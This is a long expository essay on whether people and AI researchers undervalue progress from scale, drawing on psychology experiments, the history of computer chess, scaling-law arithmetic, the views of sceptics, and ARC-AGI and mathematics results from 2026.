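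Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, asked people to forecast series of different shapes and slopes. When a trend was shallow or already slowing down, people made forecasts that were too steep. Starting from the latest figure and adjusting it too little would not explain this, because it would make every forecast too flat. People's forecasts for one series also depended on which other series they had seen in the session. To remove that influence, a further experiment showed each person a single series, and the same pattern appeared.

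Researchers concluded that people predict flatter trends than the data suggest because they have adapted to the trends they usually meet. A steep rise usually levels off, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a new product runs out of customers. Someone who knows nothing else about a series will therefore often do well to predict a slower rise than past data suggest. But this habit leads people to underestimate trends that continue for longer than most, as the growth of training compute has so far.

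Trend damping does not appear in every experiment. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extended straight-line trends in scatterplots precisely and with almost no bias. Forecasting experiments, by contrast, often use figures that represent something like sales, so people may damp a trend mainly when they have reason to think it won't last. Damping would then partly reflect a belief about the world, and presenting the numbers more clearly would not remove it.

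Some forecasts of AI progress look like trend damping, but they could also come from reasoning that budgets are limited or that a recent acceleration may be temporary. The superforecasters of 2022 expected the cost of the largest training run to grow very slowly after years of rapid growth, and Benjamin Todd's early forecasts fell about halfway between an old trend and a faster new one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show people the same series with different labels, such as "training compute" and "sales of a product", and compare how much they flatten each one.

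### Shifting baselines

People also get used to changes that have already happened. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. People wrote more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year, but they commented less when a place had the same unusual temperatures repeatedly. The paper estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on roughly the previous two to eight years.

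People had stopped remarking on the temperatures but did not seem to have adapted to them, because their posts still became more negative in tone when temperatures were extreme. The study is observational, covers under three years in one country, and measures what Twitter users chose to write about. People might also stop posting about hot weather because they have nothing new to say.

People may adjust to AI in a similar way, since an ability that astonished them in one model soon becomes something they expect of every model. But findings about temperature don't show how quickly this happens with technology. The effect would also apply to conceptual breakthroughs, which become part of the baseline once they are in everyday use, just as larger models do.

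An experiment on climate data suggests that the form of the information also matters. Liu, Snell and colleagues (*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, 2025) showed people records of a town's winters. Some saw the temperature for each year, and others saw only whether the local lake had frozen. Both records reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference across 799 participants was 0.40 standard deviations, so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66 percent of the temperature group. The team replicated the finding in further experiments with 249 people.

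This seems to happen because yes-or-no records create an illusion of sudden change. A lake that once froze in most winters and later in hardly any appears to have passed a turning point, even if the temperature rose steadily. Such records make people take gradual change more seriously, but can also make them think it was abrupt.

In AI, a list of tasks that models can or cannot do would correspond to the lake record, and a rising average score to the temperature record. If the climate result carries over, people who see the list will think AI has progressed more than people who see the score will. This would hold whether the progress came from larger models or from a new method.

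### The preference for talent over effort

One line of research addresses more directly whether people discount an achievement because of how it came about. Tsay and Banaji (2011), in *Naturals and strivers*, had professional musicians read about two pianists with equal achievements. One description stressed early signs of natural ability, and the other stressed motivation and persistence. The musicians then listened to a recording attributed to each pianist, but both recordings were of the same person. They said that effort mattered more than talent, but rated the "natural" as more talented, more likely to succeed and more worth hiring.

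Two further experiments supported the result. In one, the preference appeared again among people with musical expertise but not among those without it. In the other, each participant judged only one pianist, so nobody could compare the descriptions, and the natural still did better. Tsay (2016), in *Privileging Naturals Over Strivers*, later found a similar preference in judgements of entrepreneurs, with people willing to pass over better-qualified strivers.

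The pianist experiments have almost the right design for testing whether people consider progress less important when it comes from scale, because the achievement stays the same and only what people are told about its source changes.

However, other research suggests that people sometimes value effort more. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) found that people rated poems, paintings and a suit of armour more highly when they believed the works had taken longer to make. Later replications gave mixed results. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because people could take effort as a sign of quality in a finished object but talent as a sign of what a person can still achieve. If so, people might respect a painstakingly tuned AI model and still expect less from its developers in future.

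Researchers tried to correct exponential growth bias, but no one in the pianist experiments tried to correct the preference. The musicians showed it even though they said they believed in hard work, so asking AI researchers whether they respect engineering would be a poor way to find out whether they discount it.

### Which effects depend on the source of progress?

Of the four effects, only the preference for talent would directly make people undervalue progress specifically when it involves no new ideas. The other three depend on how a quantity changes over time, so people would misjudge a series of benchmark scores equally whether a new architecture or a larger budget produced it.

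The way people judge gradual change could still lead them indirectly to give less weight to progress from scale, if that progress usually came in small, regular steps and new ideas usually came as sudden jumps. The experiments with more data points and with frozen lakes both suggest this. But there are important exceptions to that pattern, since the large, sudden step to GPT-4 came mostly from scale, and the public paid much less attention to the reasoning model o3, a better candidate for a new idea. In those two cases, the public response seems to have depended more on how suddenly the improvement arrived than on whether it came from scale or a new idea.

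The talent finding is also only a loose analogy. Talent and effort belong to people, and someone who hires a pianist is betting on that person's future. A training run with ten times the compute requires hard engineering work, but much of what it adds is money and electricity, which people may not see as effort. They might dismiss it for a different reason, such as thinking that anyone could have paid for it. The experiments also found the preference for talent in experts but not in novices. If AI resembles music in this way, researchers should discount progress from scale the most, because they can tell a new idea from a larger training run and their careers often depend on having new ideas.

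## Do AI researchers undervalue scale, and why?

Some AI researchers think their field undervalues scale. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power had always ended up beating methods built on human expertise. Sutton thinks researchers keep failing to learn this.

### Sutton's argument and Brooks's reply

Sutton's argument begins with the falling price of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. A chess programmer might add rules about good pawn positions, and the program would play better at once. A few years later, far more computing power is available, but the added rules make the program too complicated to benefit much from it. Progress levels off until somebody succeeds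 with a simpler method that can use the extra power. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own knowledge and want that approach to win.

Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In Go, researchers tried for years to use human knowledge to reduce the need for search. Go programs succeeded about 20 years after chess programs did, by combining large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

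Language models are a test case that Sutton did not choose, since most of their growth came after his essay. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) recalls that most people in AI then assumed a person would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Today's models start without a dictionary and learn to use words by predicting text. Wright doubts that even Geoffrey Hinton, who was already promoting neural networks, foresaw how far this would go.

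These cases support a narrower conclusion than "scale matters more than ideas". Search and learning are also ideas, and switching to them sometimes took a conceptual breakthrough, as when Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM replaced grammar rules with word counts. Someone can accept the bitter lesson and still believe that progress depends on breakthroughs that let a system use more compute. Sutton's examples are also all successes, and a fair test would include problems on which researchers used a lot of computing power and gained little.

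Sutton's explanation has held up less well than his conclusion. It relies on computation getting cheaper, but most of the growth in training compute since 2020 has come from bigger budgets. A February 2026 article on the economics website Econlib suggests that people underestimated AI progress partly because they did not foresee how much companies would spend. The superforecasters of 2022 also made their worst error on spending.

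The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that large-scale learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture and training method, and collect and label the data. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no driver would make, because drivers know that stop signs are red. Developers could fix this with more training images, but Brooks thought that preparing those images would build in knowledge just as surely as programming the rule directly.

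Convolution turned out to be a poor example, because vision transformers later did without most of it by learning from more data. The general point has held up better. Networks could not benefit from many more layers until researchers invented residual connections, and developers of language models now put great effort into choosing their data.

Sutton could accept most of this, since he asks researchers in the essay to design methods that scale. The two disagree about whether work on data and training counts as building in knowledge. In Sutton's favour, a good filter for web pages can help a model with thousands of tasks, while a rule about pawns helps only with chess.

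### What "brute force" meant in chess

Chess is a good case for studying how researchers judged scale, because ratings measure playing strength and several specialists wrote down what they expected. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes two rival approaches. Knowledge-based programs were designed to recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, while "brute force" programs examined all positions up to a certain depth, measured in plies (moves by one side).

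A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking eight plies ahead leads to 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, final positions. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. If one reply already shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program stops examining that move. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the number of final positions that remain if the program always happens to try the best move first. With W moves per position and an even depth of D plies, it is

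2 × W^(D/2) − 1

For eight plies this gives 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. By 1980 Belle, a chess computer built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories, could examine 160,000 positions a second. At that speed, 3 million positions take 19 seconds and 2.3 trillion take more than five months. So an idea from the 1950s reduced the work needed for the method people called brute force by a factor of up to 750,000.

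In the late 1970s Thompson measured what deeper search was worth by having Belle play against copies of itself that looked one ply further ahead. In matches of 20 games, the three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which in turn scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. The standard rating formula converts such scores into a difference in strength:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(winner's points / loser's points)

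The fourth ply therefore added 400 × log₁₀(16/4), or about 240 rating points, and the fifth added about 170. A rule of thumb at the time was that each doubling of speed added 100 points. Each extra ply took about 5.5 times as much work, or roughly 2.5 doublings, so it should have added about 250 points. Further matches at up to nine plies suggested that each ply added less than this once the rating passed about 2,000, though 20 games are too few to measure any single step well.

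Thompson roughly estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Belle searched eight plies and had a rating of about 2,300. At a constant gain of 250 points per ply, it would have reached 3,300 at 12 plies, far above any human player, so his estimate could still hold even if each extra ply added much less.

Other specialists disagreed about when a computer would become the unchallenged expert at chess. At a 1984 panel that Marsland describes, Monty Newborn said five years, Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt said about the end of the century, and Thompson said it was inevitable but gave no date. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Newborn had been too optimistic and Marsland too pessimistic, so this small group did not consistently underestimate search.

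The wider field seems to have been more reluctant to accept that deeper search could make up for a lack of knowledge. In a playoff for the 1980 computer chess championship, Belle convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last programs to examine only selected moves. Eleven years later, Marsland wrote that the AI community still did not readily accept the idea.

### The reception of Deep Blue

According to Sutton, most computer-chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge were dismayed by Deep Blue's victory. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. Sutton was writing 22 years later and had a case to make, but Marsland had recorded similar resistance before the match.

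*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reports that Kasparov sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue. Its engineers, by contrast, knew that its advantage over other chess computers was mainly quantitative, and Moravec predicted that the people who best understand a machine's workings will be the last to credit it with a mind. This resembles the claim that people value an achievement less when they know it came from scale. But the engineers also understood chess less well than Kasparov, so they may have missed how good the moves were.

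People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Gwern accuses critics of preparing to do this with Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. As language models improved at the schemas, the critics began to explain why these had never been a good test. Gwern objects that any successful theory of intelligence must explain it in terms of parts that are not intelligent, so a critic can always call the result "just" calculation.

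The objection is fair when critics choose a test in advance and drop it after a machine passes. But people may also have learned something from the machine's success. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suspect that top-level chess required broad intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. The AI effect is also poor evidence of a bias against scale in particular, because people could react the same way to a machine that succeeded through a new theory.

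The label "brute force" was mostly accurate as a claim about how far Deep Blue's method would generalise. In 1991 alpha-beta pruning was still used mainly for games, according to Marsland. Even in Go, success depended on learning as well as search. The critics would have been wrong only if they concluded that more computation would not help elsewhere. They also complained that people don't play chess that way, which matters for understanding human thought but not for judging how well a method works. A newsletter article on the 2019 debate, Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, makes a similar distinction between fields such as speech recognition, where the goal is a better score, and the vaguer aim of "solving intelligence".

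### What reviewers and authors reward

Even researchers who correctly judge the value of scale and refinement might neglect them, because such work does little for their careers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write that peer review "places a premium on technical novelty". Authors therefore emphasise complicated models, though the gains often come from tuning, cleaner data or a better choice of problem. For example, researchers who retested language models found that tuning explained a series of improvements previously credited to new architectures. When they tuned every model equally well, LSTMs, which had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. The retrained vision networks showed the same kind of misplaced credit.

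Lipton also recalls an experienced colleague advising that a paper needed more equations to get past reviewers. These examples come from two insiders writing for a debate and do not show how often reviewers behave this way.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019, and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Performance was among these qualities in 96 percent of the papers, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent. Authors who stressed novelty usually meant a new method or theorem, and very few recommended their work for applying an existing method to a new area.

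These results only partly support the idea that incentives work against scale. Performance ranked first, and scale improves it. Authors valued efficiency mostly because it let them train larger models or use more data. Among the papers that emphasized efficiency, only 15 percent emphasized needing few resources. So authors cared about scaling but tended to present it as a benefit of a new method. The sample leaves out rejected papers, which would be the best evidence of what reviewers dislike.

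GPT-3 is a clear exception to the preference for novelty. Its developers described their approach as straightforward scaling, yet the paper won a best paper award within about half a year. Preferring novelty can also be reasonable, since a new method is cheaper to copy than a large training run.

### Who could afford to study scale?

Many researchers had no way to find out what scale could do. Gwern quotes Peter Norvig, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, who heard Hinton speak about neural networks at Berkeley around 1981. Norvig and other students built one, and it solved some toy problems. On the first real problem, it ran overnight and for another day without reaching a solution, so they returned to systems based on built-in knowledge. That was a sensible response to the only experiment they could run, but Gwern estimates that the whole run used only as much computation as a 2020 graphics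 chip performs in about a thousandth of a second.

A university could briefly afford to train models at scale in 2012, when AlexNet's developers used two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. GPT-3's training run cost around $5 million by one estimate. Before GPT-3, in 2019, Brooks had complained that such work was beyond even large university departments. Among the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, 24 percent of the older ones and 55 percent of the newer ones had authors from companies.

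### Why OpenAI built GPT-3 first

Google could have afforded to build GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Gwern attributes OpenAI's lead to its belief in the scaling hypothesis. Under the strong form of this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks on enough varied data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour.

On this account, Google Brain was too focused on products to test such an idea. Its sister laboratory DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers still had to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scaling it up. DeepMind spent heavily on compute once a method had proved itself, as with its game-playing systems, so it disagreed with OpenAI mainly about when to scale. OpenAI had less secure funding and could not win by copying DeepMind. It bet on scale and set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit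 to pay for computing power.

Gwern judged these laboratories from outside, partly from what researchers wrote on Twitter. The essay also points out that five months after GPT-3, nobody had published a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. But five months is a short time to plan, pay for and train such a model. According to Gwern's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions by May 2022, and DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority.

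According to the follow-up, the consensus at first was that GPT-3 was a disappointing paper, because so much extra compute had produced only moderate gains on benchmarks. Months later, researchers said they had expected the results. By 2022, they dismissed further gains as "just" engineering. If the same people said all this, they first underestimated what scale would do and then treated the results as unimportant. However, Gwern does not show that they were the same people, and he had strong views on the matter.

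Gwern had made mistakes about scale too. In the 2020 essay, Gwern admits to having doubted the scaling hypothesis for years and expected the gains to shrink by about 100 billion parameters. The essay also called an arms race unlikely. In 2022 Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. A later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calls this "the most important wrong prediction", because ChatGPT's success panicked those companies into releasing theirs. Gwern also expected too much of scale in at least one respect, predicting that the largest vision models would become resistant to images deliberately altered to fool them. A 2025 note says this had not yet been proven.

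The people who bet on scale were also AI researchers, so the field as a whole did not undervalue it. Opinion was already divided before GPT-3. Brooks wrote in 2019 that many newcomers favoured large networks and massive computing power, while participants at a National Academy of Sciences workshop preferred to design specialised structure. Undervaluing scale seems to have been most common among researchers who had committed to other methods or could not afford to test scale themselves.

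### What researchers expect from scale now

Only 27 percent of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 3.57 among AI safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among people in industry.

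The low average in industry is surprising if you expect people at companies to believe in scale most. But Field's sample included fewer than 20 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, and only about a tenth of those invited took part. The survey was also done before AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, which may have changed some minds.

These answers do not show that researchers undervalue scale. "Existing paradigms" includes refinements as well as larger models, and someone can expect large gains from both and still think general intelligence needs something more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that both sides of the debate expect benchmark scores to keep rising. They disagree about whether those gains will carry over to tasks unlike anything in the training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites chess engines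 as a case in which more computing power means more intelligence. It suggests that if this holds generally, which it leaves open, scaling might be enough to take AI from human-level to superhuman ability. But a chess engine works with exact rules and a clear winner, so its record can't show what more compute will do where a good answer is harder to define.

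## When is it right to discount gains from scale?

Sceptics of scale have a good argument that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. If each improvement takes many times the resources of the last, developers will eventually run short of money, electricity or text, and progress will slow until somebody finds a better method. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using the same scaling laws that persuaded developers to build larger models.

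### What each cut in error costs

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and asks how much compute a given accuracy requires. With a for accuracy, C for compute and k for a constant, the answer is

C = k × a^20

If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power -0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, because 1/0.05 is 20. The corresponding exponent is 13 for parameters and 11 for data, so someone who could only add data would need about 2,000 times as much of it to halve the loss.

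Smaller cuts are expensive too. Lowering the loss by 10 percent takes (1/0.9)^20, or 8.2, times the compute, and the next 10 percent takes 8.2 times as much again. GPT-3's training run cost around $5 million. If prices and methods had stayed the same since then, better models would have cost this much:

| Loss compared with GPT-3's | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million |
| 90% | $41 million |
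| 81% | $340 million |
| 73% | $2.8 billion |
| 66% | $23 billion |

Better methods reduce the compute needed, but Ord argues that they only lower the constant k, by a factor of about three a year, and leave the power of 20 unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are mostly consistent with this, except that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the power from about 15 to 11 in their fits, which measure the loss above a floor.

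Ord's formula leaves out the floor. With the floor and exponent that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a million times. A curve approaching a floor also flattens more than a power law would. This could explain the flattening that Ord notes in DeepMind's Chinchilla study and takes as a sign of even worse scaling.

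Ord accepts that scaling has worked. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was plainly better. Progress has been impressive each year but poor for the money spent. By Ord's figures, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, enough for another 10 percent cut in loss in about ten months. So while inputs are still growing this fast, a small scaling exponent is no reason to expect little from next year's models.

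A lower loss is also only a means to an end. Ord accepts that a model's practical and financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy. For example, a programming model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may go from writing programs that fail to writing programs that run.

In an early estimate for programming, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. It projected 80 percent for $1 billion and only 90 percent for $1 trillion. The slowdown remains when the scores are converted to log-odds, since the first tenfold increase adds 0.48 and each of the last three adds about 0.27.

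These projections were a poor guide to what followed. CSET noted that users had already beaten them by applying existing models more cleverly, and GPT-5 later scored 93.4 percent on HumanEval, a test of the same kind. CSET also saw signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but it continued to grow rapidly. The projections covered only the gains from spending more on one method, and developers had other ways to improve their models.

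### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the computation that a dollar buys has grown by only about 30 percent a year. To keep up that pace, spending on the largest run has to increase by a factor of 5/1.3, or about 3.8, each year. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. After five more years at that rate, one run would cost about $340 billion, and after seven, $5 trillion, which no company could pay.

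If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. A tenfold increase would then take almost nine years, compared with 17 months at the recent rate. Better methods would still bring some progress, but a forecast that extends the recent trend through the 2030s needs an explanation of who will pay for the compute.

Other limits may arrive sooner. Ord lists electricity, chip-making capacity, and training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run with a hundred times as much compute needs ten times as much text, and the supply of human writing is limited. Developers can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder for subjects without a clear right answer.

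The case for discounting gains from scale is strong over a decade or more and weak over a year or two. But Ord adds that the limits of scaling alone may not matter if scaling lasts long enough to produce systems that can find better methods themselves.

### Growth curves that flattened

Aircraft speed shows the risk of extrapolating a trend. The official record for a piloted aeroplane rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and nobody has beaten it since. At the same growth rate, it would have reached about 16,500 km/h by 2013. Airliners now cruise at roughly the same speed as the first jets did around 1960. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, and few passengers would pay for the fuel. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003.

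The clock speed of computer processors, the number of steps they take per second, levelled off around 2005 because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers then put more processors on each chip, and computation per dollar kept rising. Someone who tracked only clock speed would have thought computing had stopped improving, just before graphics processors made AlexNet possible.

Language models have so far looked more like chips, since reasoning training produced gains when a larger model, GPT-4.5, disappointed. This doesn't show that researchers will find another way to use compute next time. Both histories are also convenient choices, because everyone knows how they ended. A fair estimate of how often such trends flatten would need a list of technologies picked without regard to the outcome.

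### Practising for the test

A higher score means less if developers prepared specifically for the benchmark. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to companies training models on many tasks that resemble the test. In an interview excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he calls this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. The approach worked, and the top scores had risen to 40–50 percent by December 2025.

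*A Bear Case*, a March 2025 forum post by Thane Ruthenis, extends the objection to language models in general. Ruthenis thinks they are good at tasks whose solutions appear in their training data and at very similar tasks, and that people overestimate how far the models generalise because nobody knows everything the data contain. Ruthenis expected reasoning training to produce tools that work reliably in some fixed settings but fail outside them, and benchmark scores to rise without much else changing.

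It is reasonable to discount a higher score until the gain also appears on tests the developers did not prepare for. When researchers retrained ResNet-50, for example, most of its gain on ImageNet disappeared on other image collections. But this objection can't be refuted if every success is taken as proof that the task was in the training data. Ruthenis avoided this problem by saying that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics, which Ruthenis did not expect.

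### What the sceptics think is missing

The best-known sceptics disagree about what scaling lacks. In their 2024 essay *AI Scaling Myths*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, not which new abilities it will gain. Scaling laws still don't predict abilities nobody has tested, but Mertens and colleagues show that scores on an existing test can rise quite regularly with compute.

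Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to language models in particular. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." LeCun wants systems that learn how the world works from sights, sounds and their own actions. His JEPA design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out details such as individual pixels. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen.

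Human learning is the best evidence that better methods exist. A teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driverless cars have travelled more than 200 million miles. But a better method may need scale too. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds models of the physical world, told Transformer that current models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they would need far more data, and video of people doing everyday tasks is harder to collect than text.

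Gary Marcus expects the first general AI to combine deep learning with something else. François Chollet favours combining it with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves a given problem. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he attributes the breakthroughs of the 2010s largely to cheaper computing. But in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

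Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, holds a milder view. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". His view is consistent with scale having worked and with new ideas needing a lot of compute.

Many specialists share some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI experts in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites this as support for Chollet. But the survey, like Field's, covered the final goal and not gains along the way.

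### Does needing a new paradigm mean a long wait?

Scott Alexander thinks that sceptics draw the wrong conclusion even if they are right about language models. In May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he asked how long the next advance as large as the transformer should take. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. One common form of it gives the chance that nothing replaces a method within the next t years, if the method is T years old:

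chance = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance that it still has no successor after t more years is 9 / (9 + t). That puts the chance of a successor at 25 percent after three years and 50 percent after nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same calculation gives a 25 percent chance of another advance of that size within about five years. The need for a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to assume that general AI is many decades away.

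The formula also gives a 25 percent chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, so a sceptic could use it to argue that the wait will be long. The estimate depends on what counts as the same kind of advance. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. He replies that the gaps should shorten because the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will soon contribute.

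His better argument is that a new idea could now be scaled up faster. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The chips and data centres now exist, so a new method could start with far more compute than the transformer had. The extra compute would help less if the method needed data that nobody had collected, as Odyssey's models do, or if it ran badly on existing chips.

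Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer. By Alexander's argument, that would be a reason to be uncertain about dates but only a weak reason for comfort.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs a rival company, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. Cao thinks such a model can never produce a truly new idea by itself. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test a closely related ability, solving unfamiliar problems.

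In the first version, a person or program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The organisers keep some puzzles private so that nobody can train on the answers. The two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, reports that AI systems' scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024.

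Scaling up ordinary language models barely raised their scores on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent. In a statement that Willison (2024) reprinted, Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

The jump from 5 to 75.7 percent is so large that it is hard to credit to ordinary scaling. It adds 4.1 to the log-odds. At the rate that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, that would take about 150,000 times as much training compute, though the rate may differ between benchmarks. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, which explains some of the gain. Using 172 times as much compute while answering raised o3's score only modestly, to 87.5 percent.

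The third version was much harder to prepare for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. Chollet predicted in the interview that companies would raise scores on this version too, at greater expense.

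They needed about six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 percent in the same two setups in November, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The adapted score therefore measures the model together with OpenAI's software, but that software contains no instructions for the games. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so long deliberation at each move can't explain the result.

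Astra also succeeded without trying everything. It wrote compact notes about the rules of each game and planned from them. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. The organisers had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, because a program that searches blindly wastes many moves.

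Companies may have trained their models on similar games, and keeping the levels private doesn't rule that out. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems, and does not call Astra a general intelligence. Even so, Astra learned the rules of particular games it had not seen, with less experience than people needed. Anyone who claims that systems built from language models can't handle novelty now has to define "novelty" more narrowly.

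OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This doesn't show whether the gains came from larger training runs, refinements or an unpublished idea.

### The mathematics of 2026

Famous open problems are a stricter test, since nobody can train a model on a solution that does not exist. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many constraints. Each constraint links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. The conjecture is that it can be extremely hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that such problems stay hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

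In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often encode a possible solution so that a quick check of a few places reveals errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, unlike the codes specialists had used. She still suspected a proof with a more natural code might exist.

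That is good evidence that a scaled-up system can invent something. Moshkovitz read the proof quickly, and no one fully understood it yet, but she was well placed to recognise a familiar construction. The same release included a faster matrix multiplication method that Aaronson says used a completely different approach from earlier record-setting methods.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret. Prime numbers are spread almost as if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Below one million, this rule gives about 78,628 primes, and there are 78,498. According to the hypothesis, such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the range. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

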